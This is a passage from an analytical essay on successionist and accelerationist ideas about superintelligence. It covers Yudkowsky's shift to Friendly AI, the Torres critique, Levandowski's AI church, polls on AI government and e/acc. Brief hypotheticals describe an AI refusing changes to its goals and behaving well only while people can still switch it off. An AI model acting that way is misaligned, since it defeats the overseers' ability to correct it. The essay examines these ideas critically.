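
These beliefs made Yudkowsky hostile to safety measures. He thought that what people now call alignment was a mistake, and warned that programming human goals into a superintelligence was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". He believed that only some kind of insanity could shield such a machine from the truth, and that an insane machine might scour the Earth bare. The *Plan* also recommends fighting any attempt to regulate AI and, if that fails, evading the rules, perhaps by moving the project to Australia or China. Some of his reasons did not depend on successionism, such as his fear that a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.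 In any case, he was in no position to do much harm. He told den Otter, "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power."

### Where the argument broke

Intelligence helps a mind find out what is true and predict the results of possible actions. To choose an action, the mind also needs a way to rank those results. A chess program ranks winning above losing. Making it more intelligent will help it win, but no fact it learns about chess will oblige it to prefer losing. Similarly, a superintelligence could know everything about human morality, including why people care about it, and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do.

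In 1998, Yudkowsky would have replied that a machine able to rewrite itself would drop goals it couldn't justify. But the machine would use its present goals to judge whether a new version of itself was an improvement. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a version with nobler aims would make fewer, so it has a reason to refuse the change. It would give up a goal for lack of justification only if it already cared about justification. Thoughtful people do care about that, which may be why Yudkowsky assumed the machine would too.

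The algebra was also flawed. Even if the universe contains no moral truth for a machine to discover, people love their children and don't want to die, so the second branch is not worth zero if the machine might kill them all. If L is the expected loss in that branch, the comparison becomes p(V − W) − (1 − p)L. This can easily be negative, and the probabilities he had cancelled now matter a great deal. The formula also leaves out the case in which a moral truth exists and the machine understands it perfectly but doesn't act on it.

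A dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard illustrates that last case. Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, that a machine better than people at recognising happiness would not be fooled by those. That is a fair point about recognition, but a machine could recognise exactly what its makers had meant by happiness and still pursue whatever goal its training had given it.

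Some philosophers would still side with the younger Yudkowsky. Moral internalists hold that anyone who truly judges an act to be right is moved to do it. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked why Yudkowsky's worries weren't a distraction from real problems. Yudkowsky granted that if moral internalism is true, all sufficiently advanced AIs will be nice and his institute's work was never necessary. Philosophers have not settled the question, so it would be reckless to build a superintelligence that is safe only if the internalists are right.

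### His own account of the mistake

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says that his most embarrassing error was to take "a mysterious view of morality". When someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he recalls, he brushed the question aside because he thought it obvious that ethics took intelligence. By his account, he began around 2000 to work on giving an AI a morality, but only as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. Working on the details gradually undermined the theory that had made them seem unnecessary. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his realisation that he might have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry out his earlier plans.

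He wrote these essays several years after the events to teach readers to think clearly, and he made his younger self a character called "Eliezer1997" whose blunders illustrate the lessons. People tidy up stories of that kind, but this one can be checked against the older *Principles*, as revised in April 2001. There he says he was once sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still marks this as "probably true", but he no longer knows whether the machines' ethics would resemble kindness, and he says the invention of Friendly AI has complicated things. So in 2001 he was partway through the change, much as the later essays describe.

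By 1998 Yudkowsky had noticed that an AI might kill everyone, though the essays could leave the impression that he had not. He thought then that if it did, it would probably have a good reason. He later realized that it might kill everyone for the sake of something worthless.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence designed to be good for humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it by its behaviour. Any AI that can make plans in the real world must produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", however intelligent it later becomes. This excludes methods that depend on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because these will eventually fail. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

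He also worried that the programmers might be wrong about what is good. He proposed that the AI treat whatever they told it about its goals as evidence of what they were trying to convey. It would then take later corrections as useful information and have no reason to resist them. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what was right. If somebody wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, it would redesign itself accordingly.

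He kept much of his old trust in superior minds, but he now thought they would deserve it only if people had built them properly. One of his short summaries of Friendliness was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" gives individuals a say that they had lacked in his thinking in 1998, when he expected their wishes to disappear. He also kept his grand hopes. The following January, he asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* whether people who lived forever would have to alter their minds to avoid getting bored.

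His view of policy changed less. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign. He had changed his mind about what kind of superintelligence to build, but he still wanted one built and did not want work on AI to stop.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal about what a superintelligence should aim at. He illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this, and who cared about what Fred was after, would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for all of humanity, roughly like this:

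1. It studies the people who now exist, including what they want and how they come to change their minds.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It acts where these improved wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. It needs more agreement to steer people into one narrow future than to keep them out of one.
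4. If the improved humanity would prefer some other arrangement, the AI replaces itself with that.

Yudkowsky hoped that this would stop people from fighting over whose values to install, since the programmers' values would count for no more than anyone else's. He did not know how to build such a thing, and he warned readers that the ideas would soon be out of date.

The proposal is partly reformist. It assumes that people as they are now are not informed or mature enough for a superintelligence to do as they say. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can easily end up ignoring what the actual people want, and the warning applies here. If an AI announced that a wiser humanity would want to abolish some religion, believers would have no way to check, and the AI might treat their objections as evidence that they were not yet wise.

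In Yudkowsky's defence, the standard comes from the people themselves. A friend who won't buy cigarettes for a smoker who wishes he didn't want them isn't bullying him. The AI is also supposed not to act when the improved people disagree. That is reassuring, but the AI would have little to do if they disagreed about nearly everything, which they might, because people's conclusions often depend on the order in which they learn things.

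An improved humanity could conceivably decide that it ought to be replaced. Yudkowsky had considered a similar possibility in the *Principles*, where he supposed that the machines might be right to break us up for atoms. In that case, he wrote, if we were enhanced enough to understand the issues, "we would agree and commit suicide". In 2000 he took this as a reason to accept whatever the machine did, but the 2004 proposal required the machine to work out whether we would agree before it did anything to anyone.

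### Torres's charge

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that companies train modern AIs instead of designing them, so they end up with goals nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a superintelligence would pursue its goals with resources people need to live, and everyone would die. They want an international agreement to halt the work. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, objects that their case depends on too many things nobody can foresee.

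Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, agrees with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but accuses them of hiding what they want instead. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, argues that they count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so they wouldn't call it extinction if our own species died out and left such descendants. On this reading, they object only to our being replaced by something worse. Torres calls their ideal "digital eugenics" and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, partly because, in Torres's view, nobody could control a machine that constantly rewrites itself.

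Torres's Truthdig article quotes Yudkowsky at length. In a conversation with Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, he said that he didn't mind the idea of something better replacing him, and that his concern was that the replacement wouldn't be better. He told Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to become a worthy successor to humanity, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and spoke of a future that might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

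Torres is right that much of the old ideal remains. Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella is close to what he wrote in 1998, except that he now asks for a guarantee that the successors will be worth having. The remark about children is also troubling, because parents might face heavy pressure if most people agreed with it.

But Torres goes too far in concluding that the authors don't care whether our species goes extinct. Yudkowsky told Faggella that this trade-off is not the one we face. In the conversation about children, he saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth and refuse any brain upgrade. The park sounds more like a place people left to live inside computers than the site of a massacre. He could reply to Torres that a species that ends because its members chose to become something else has not suffered what a murdered species has. Torres could answer that people may not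 choose very freely when they live beside much more powerful neighbours.

The complaint about concealment has some force, because a reader of the title could easily think the authors never want superintelligence. They say on the book's website, though, that humanity should build it someday, and Torres quotes a 2024 report from their institute that says "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Their hopes don't affect whether their argument about the danger is sound. When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky similarly replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people.

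### The institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They founded it to build a superintelligence. In the *Plan*, as he updated it after the founding, Yudkowsky expected a private research team to design the AI. An early notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, describes the long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly, though by then the Singularity Institute was also urging other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI.

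Ten years later, *Singularity Summit* (2010), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating such an AI. The institute was not yet very well run. Karnofsky criticised it on GiveWell's behalf in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, generally accepted the complaints about its past competence. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

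For years Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could stop AI. He told Horgan in 2016 that even if he were king of the world, he could see no reasonable law that would delay it for very long, and he imagined a secret research project on an island instead. His warnings attracted people who wanted to build AGI as well as people who feared it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

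The institute turned against building superintelligence nearly twenty years after "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". Between 2000 and 2004 Yudkowsky had decided that a superintelligence would be good only if somebody designed it to be. By the 2020s he and his colleagues believed that nobody would work out how to do this in time. In 2024 the institute made persuading governments and the public its main work, ahead of technical research, and it now campaigns for an international halt.

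## The wish to be governed by better machines

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would at least have made a superintelligence follow what wiser versions of people would want. A cruder idea is that a machine should be in charge because people are unreliable. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, saw the beginnings of this attitude among engineers and managers he knew, and attacked it in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964).

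### Wiener's gadget worshipers

Wiener thought curiosity about automata was legitimate, but he considered some motives for building them sinful. He had in mind what he called the "gadget worshiper", a powerful man impatient with human limitations, especially people's undependability and unpredictability. One can recognise him by his subordinates, who are meek and industrious and show little initiative. He is delighted to learn that a machine could do some of their work, because it is quick and obedient, never talks back and needs no consideration.

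Wiener also suspected gadget worshipers of wanting to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions. Shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and armies put some blank cartridges among a firing squad's live ones. A machine that nobody fully understands but people presume to be objective can serve the same purpose. Wiener expected that whoever pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in this way. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any given case, and he named no one.

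These two motives can lead to different arrangements. The impatient manager wants a perfect servant and intends to stay in command. The person who dreads responsibility wants the machine to decide, which could end in government by machines. But that person may just be afraid of being blamed, and need not think badly of humanity.

Wiener saw a danger in a machine that serves perfectly, because it would never reproach its owner for doing wrong, even with a questioning glance. Human subordinates sometimes refuse orders or delay carrying them out. A gadget worshiper would consider this unreliable, but it also restrains him.

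Wiener's colleagues mostly ignored this side of his work. The historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about it, and they typically answered that Wiener was a great mathematician but eccentric, according to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*.

### Way of the Future

In September 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving car programme, filed papers in California to create a religious organisation called Way of the Future. IBTimes UK reported that state documents listed him as its chief executive and president. Solon (2017) reported in the *Guardian* that its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping that Godhead.

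Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that people were going to create something that "will effectively be a god", though not one that causes hurricanes. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes his reason, which was that it would be a billion times smarter than the smartest human. According to The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously*, he hoped the machine, though in charge, would see people as its "beloved elders", take care of them and still think they should have rights.

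Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes the website of Levandowski's church, which promised "a peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge" of the planet but added that it might be important for machines to see who was friendly to their cause. Levandowski also asked, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?", comparing how machines might treat us with how we treat animals now.

In these remarks Levandowski seems to have reasoned that something much cleverer than us will end up in charge, so we should get on good terms with it, and he did not complain that people are wicked or unreliable. Someone could follow his advice out of fear, but his church also meant to help bring the godhead about, which goes beyond prudence. There was some reformism in it too, since he said later that the church would let ordinary people shape how technology "should be built to improve you".

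The church barely existed. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) reports that its tax records showed no activities, assets, revenue or expenses between 2015 and 2017. Futurism's *True Believer* adds that the church never had a physical location, rituals or gatherings. Levandowski had planned for it to fund AI research. A TechCrunch extract posted on Slashdot gives its balance as $175,172 as far back as 2017, and when the church closed it gave exactly that sum to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. It therefore apparently spent nothing on research or anything else between 2017 and its closure. Google, by comparison, had paid Levandowski more than $120 million in incentives.

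Some people suspected the church was a stunt. In February 2017 Google's self-driving car business sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him if he did not cooperate. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died, and he later told the press about the church. The lawsuit may explain the timing of the bylaws and the publicity, but not why he founded the church, which he did 17 months before anyone sued. Webb Keane, an anthropologist whom Valentino consulted, thought only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere.

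Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, and Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) dates its official dissolution to the end of that year, though some later accounts say 2021, when the press found out. He said that the Black Lives Matter movement had inspired him to do something with a more immediate effect, and that he still believed in the church's mission. He also pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Google, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of his 18-month prison sentence.

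Levandowski announced a revival in November 2023 and claimed that "a couple thousand people" had joined. A year later Valentino could find only a Reddit group with 342 members, and could not tell whether Levandowski was involved. Its moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press", and added that "it" did not mean a press team.

Levandowski spent these years working on self-driving vehicles at Google, Uber and his own companies, and nobody seems to have linked his beliefs or his church to a design decision or safety practice at any of them. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* (Bojanovska Popovska, 2025) treats the church as the first AI-based church registered under American law. The church raises questions about what counts as a religion, but it is poor evidence about AI developers in general because, as far as anyone can tell, it had one committed member.

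### Resignation and desire

By November 2026, government by AI had become a much more ordinary topic in San Francisco. That month, in *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) described a conversation with an employee of one of the big AI companies. The employee expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all went well. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no other option once it arrived. He still considered such rule much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

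Teslo reports that many people in the city regard a "handover", in which humanity survives and lets AI direct its future, as one of the better outcomes. She had moved there only three weeks earlier, and she gives no count of the people who say this.

The employee ranks human self-government first, rule by a benevolent AI second and extinction last. Someone who thinks people are unfit to govern themselves would rank AI rule first. If asked to choose only between AI rule and extinction, both would choose AI rule, and a listener could wrongly conclude that both want it. An interviewer would learn more by asking whether they would prevent superintelligence if they could. The employee's remark suggests that he might, while Levandowski, whose church existed to help create the godhead, presumably would not have.

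Teslo also quotes a recent essay by Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander wrote, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. This is a wish to be governed by a better machine, but only if people are satisfied that it is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could tell.

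Resignation can do some of the same harm as desire. An employee who believes nobody can stop superintelligence has little reason to support a slowdown, and by continuing to work on it he helps make his belief true. That belief is open to dispute. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Teslo considers the most concrete account of a handover, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, but AI Futures Project thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

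### What the public says about government by algorithm

In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries (Bischof, 2019). According to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, a quarter of respondents would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. In the same poll, however, 70% said that unchecked innovation could do more harm than good.

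In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries a different question. NBC Washington reports that it asked how they would feel about cutting the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51% were in favour, and in China 75%, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Support was 31% in Britain, and Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that majorities opposed the idea in the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%).

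These numbers are rougher than the headlines suggest. If the centre divided its sample evenly, it questioned about 250 people in each country, for a margin of error of about six percentage points. Protothema puts British opposition at 69%, so the published figures don't account for anyone who was undecided. The rise from 25% to 51% doesn't show that enthusiasm doubled in two years, because giving an AI some seats in a parliament is a much smaller step than letting it make the decisions.

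The 2021 question also combined two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an algorithm, and some respondents may have cared only about the first. *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (Sharecast News, 2021) quotes Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director, who pointed to a decades-long decline of belief in democracy. That is a reasonable guess, but the published answers can't confirm it. The centre could have offered half the respondents the same cut with the seats going to citizens chosen by lot. Equal support for that version would have shown that the algorithm was not the attraction. In the same survey, only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding on their own welfare payments or work visas, which suggests that many of the 51% disliked politicians more than they trusted machines.

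Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar tested more directly whether distrust of people predicts trust in machines. In a 2022 study of content moderation (removing harmful posts from websites), they found that people who distrusted other humans tended to view machines more favourably as moderators. Wiener would have expected this pattern. But moderating posts is very different from governing a country, and nobody seems to have published the same test for government.

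The people who gave an AI some seats in parliament also did not agree to a ruler they could never remove, because the remaining human members could vote to take the seats back.

### Machiavellianism and mind uploading

Some AI safety researchers have worried that callous people would be especially keen to copy their minds into computers, and might use the resulting powers to subjugate everyone else. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for evidence of this among 1,007 English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

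Participants first answered questions about disgust and personality and judged 12 dilemmas about harming one person to save others. They then read a story, based on an online text by Yudkowsky, in which a scientist uses tiny robots to perform Moravec's operation on himself. Finally, they judged the scientist's actions, including whether he should be punished.

People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, or manipulative, calculating selfishness, approved slightly more. The correlation was 0.18, so one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Approval correlated more strongly with willingness to harm one person to save several (0.26) and most strongly with sensitivity to sexual disgust (−0.32), with more sensitive people approving less.

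The team had predicted that psychopathy would be linked to approval. That link disappeared when they simplified their statistical model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which fitted better. They label this analysis exploratory in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives the impression that they had planned it. A result found this way needs to be confirmed in a new sample. The later paper *Human enhancement and personality* cites the study as linking both traits to approval, without mentioning that the psychopathy link disappeared in the simpler model.

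The meaning of approval is also unclear here. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that Machiavellian people may see uploading as a means of controlling others, but participants were judging someone else's choice, and a manipulative person may just be slow to condemn anybody. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, which also reports on 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered. In any case, uploading has more to do with escaping death than with putting a machine in charge of humanity.

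None of these results can be applied to AI researchers. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their participants as "ordinary" people and call for repeating the study among transhumanists, most of whom are not AI engineers either. Researchers are a selected group with unusual training and jobs, so a weak correlation in the general public may disappear or reverse among them. They also know more about how AI systems fail, which could make them warier of putting an algorithm in parliament than voters who are mainly frustrated with politicians. The surveys of researchers described earlier did not cover any of this.

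### Oversight as a defect

Anyone who, like Dietrich, thinks human judgement is the main problem will see human oversight of AI as a defect. For routine decisions they may be right. Suppose a machine gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong. A human reviewer catches half of its mistakes but also overrules 5% of its correct decisions. The reviewer prevents 50 errors and introduces 495, so oversight is worth having only if a typical machine error does about ten times as much damage as a typical mistaken veto. An engineer who has watched people override good systems for bad reasons could honestly conclude that the machine should run without human review.

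The calculation changes when the machine governs, because some of its errors could be catastrophic and permanent. Fifty such errors would matter far more than 495 unnecessary vetoes. The engineer also has to know the machine's error rate, and people normally learn that by checking its work and seeing what happens when it is wrong.

Wiener argued that correction matters because we usually get what we want by trying something, comparing the result with our intentions and turning back if necessary. If we build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, we have to foresee everything. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take control when it was about to hit a tree. He also doubted that failsafe devices would be enough, since engineers can only design them for dangers they have already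 recognised.

A ruler that nobody can correct needs far more proof beforehand than a tool does. If a tool passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (statisticians' usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). That may be fine for a tool, because its owner can repair it or stop using it. A ruler that made one grave decision a week and failed at that rate would get one wrong about every six years, and nobody could reverse it. Trials also imitate ruling poorly, because people can still switch the machine off during them, and it might behave well only for that reason.

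An advocate of handover could reply that human rulers also lack such proof, and they command nuclear weapons. That is true, but human rulers die, lose elections and fall in revolutions. People could give a machine limited powers for a fixed term and renew them if it governed well. A foolish electorate might dismiss an excellent ruler, but nobody would have to be certain at the start that the machine would govern well.

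Keeping the formal power to correct machines may not be enough either. Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can act so much faster than people that human criticism may come long after it could do any good. A parliament that could dismiss an AI but took a year to understand what the AI had done would have little control over it.

Careful advocates of superintelligence accept much of this. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to allow time to solve alignment. Ten years might produce much better evidence that a machine would govern well, but it would not settle Teslo's other objection, that most of humanity has never consented to such a government.

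## Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. Its founders offered a theory of where the universe is heading, in which human beings are not essential. They did not claim that people are too wicked to preserve, as Dietrich had, or too unreliable to be in charge. Two earlier writers had imagined a future in which human concerns would hardly matter.

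### De Garis and Land

In 2005 the computer scientist Hugo de Garis published a book about "artilects", his word for godlike machines. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 summary of the book, he estimates that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom might process 10⁴⁰. But he says that supercomputers had almost matched the brain's rate and were still far from intelligent, so these numbers are weak evidence of how intelligent an artilect would be.

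De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would support building them, "Terrans" would oppose it, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves. A Cosmist thinks that people live "a puny 80 years" in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and that our preoccupations look pathetic by comparison. Building a god would also give irreligious scientists something to revere. The comparison with the universe expresses a sort of contempt for people because they are small and short-lived. It is also not a very good argument, since the number of stars doesn't make human lives matter less. De Garis's other arguments for Cosmism are that curiosity, the robot industry and military rivalry will make artilects impossible to stop. Someone who dreaded the machines could accept these arguments, as they could Moravec's forecast.

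He predicted that the Terrans would eventually try to exterminate the Cosmists and the resulting war would kill billions. He got this figure by extending a curve through only three death tolls, those of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, even though they might decide to wipe us out. Typically 40% to 60% said yes. People who attend such talks are an unusual sample, and their votes didn't commit them to anything. De Garis called himself "highly ambivalent" and said he feared for his grandchildren, but he was directing a four-year project to build an artificial brain.

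Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human beings. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a *New Yorker* article, quotes a talk he gave in 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." He later moved to Shanghai, and his politics shifted from the revolutionary left to the anti-democratic right. *The no-human future* (2026) attributes both positions to a wish to attack the narcissism of thinking that the universe revolves around us. Land's complaint about people therefore concerned their self-importance more than their cruelty. He gives them little role in the process he describes. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), he said, "You can't command the process, but you can move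 with it."

### The founding texts

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google X, started e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes his May 2022 tweet introducing it, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the reasoning behind e/acc that July.

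They start from the claim that when energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and to preserve and copy its own form. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. On this view, living things reproduce because more of them will use up energy faster. They see intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, since it lets a creature spot patterns that help it get resources.

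Effective accelerationists describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people. They argue that capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because market competition directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation. They give Land some credit for this idea. They say that people should help this process along rather than try to slow it, and describe this as following the "will of the universe".

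Their case against regulation relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulators reduce this variance and so slow adaptation. But natural selection uses variance by letting the less fit die out, which works when there are many competitors and most failures are small. If an AI experiment killed everybody, no better-adapted civilisation would be left on Earth to carry on.

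Jezos and bayeslord also argue that nobody can steer something as complicated as society with models simple enough for people to understand. This argument has some merit, and it resembles the quietists' objection to grand moral projects. But it is an equally good reason to doubt that anyone knows what will happen if we speed everything up.

### What England's physics shows

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, studied matter that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while some outside force keeps pushing on it. They began with a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which says that the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards. From this they worked out what makes one outcome, A, more likely than another, B. In simplified form,

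ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = D + R + H − F.

D is the difference between A and B in how much disorder they allow. R is the difference in how easily the system could return to where it started, which depends on the barriers in the way. H is the difference in the average heat given off in reaching A or B, and F is the difference in how much that heat fluctuates.

All else being equal, matter therefore tends to end up in arrangements that absorbed a lot of work as they formed and reliably shed it as heat. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this without life, intelligence or self-replication, using a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. They then make the left-hand barrier and the energy level beyond it rise and fall together. The particle mostly hops left when the barrier is low, giving off heat as it does. If the original barrier is ten times the thermal energy,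 their formula makes hops to the left about 27 times as common as hops to the right.

Jezos and bayeslord kept H and mostly dropped the other three terms. Perunov and colleagues describe competing pressures and warn that the path with the highest average dissipation isn't necessarily a likely one. In a 2015 passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England adds that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concludes that we can't generally assume dissipation will keep increasing.

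The post itself, on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but argues that it probably doesn't predict much about life. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth but has no life. Calculating R for a whole planet would require understanding all the chemistry that could happen on it, and anyone who understood that would hardly need the equation. The theory also doesn't cover the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside the universe to push on it.

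Entropy would also be an odd thing to aim for. Merging two black holes, each three times as massive as the Sun, would create more entropy than a civilisation using all the power of the Milky Way could produce in billions of years. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy would do better to put matter into black holes than to build a civilisation.

Physicists have not settled how much dissipative adaptation explains, even in its own domain. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls it "still somewhat controversial". England has also resisted sweeping interpretations of his work. In *Dan Brown Can’t Cite Me to Disprove God* (2017), he objected to a thriller in which a character suggests that a fictional Jeremy England may have found the physical principle behind the origin of life.

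### From what happens to what people should do

Even if the physics did show that the universe tends towards more intelligence, people would have a duty to further that tendency only if it led somewhere good. In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body go back into circulation. The doctor may be right about what will happen to the nitrogen and phosphorus, but that doesn't give him a reason to let her die.

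It is also strange for a movement to assist a law of nature, since an overwhelming tendency doesn't need supporters. If regulators can hold the tendency back, as e/acc's supporters fear, then people have to choose whether to support it, and its existence doesn't settle that choice.

According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, adherents tend to answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That answer addresses what will win rather than what is good. Few people conclude that medicine is a mistake because everyone eventually dies.

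Verdon came closer to a real answer in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* gives a listener's rough reconstruction. Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon replied that evolution had made people like friendship, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The listener thought this unfair, and Verdon may only have been explaining where values come from. But people don't have to want what evolution favours just because it shaped their values. People enjoy sex because it led their ancestors to have children, but a couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about their own values.

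The argument works better with the added premise that more conscious intelligence is good in itself. But the thermodynamics then becomes unnecessary, and e/acc's supporters have to answer the same objections as Shiller. They also need the machines to be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the fastest way to spread intelligence through the galaxy might leave no consciousness in it.

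### Abundance for humans

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which they say distinguishes it from transhumanism. They think consciousness will have to move into non-biological hardware to reach the stars, and they compare putting humans at the centre with believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. They express no wish to harm anybody, but they say little about what would happen to people who want to stay as they are.

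Only parts of the movement, including Jezos, describe themselves as "post-humanists". Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography, but he seems to have meant something much milder by it. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, quotes with great amusement a tweet in which Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat and says that he and his allies care deeply about "creating as much human abundance as possible".

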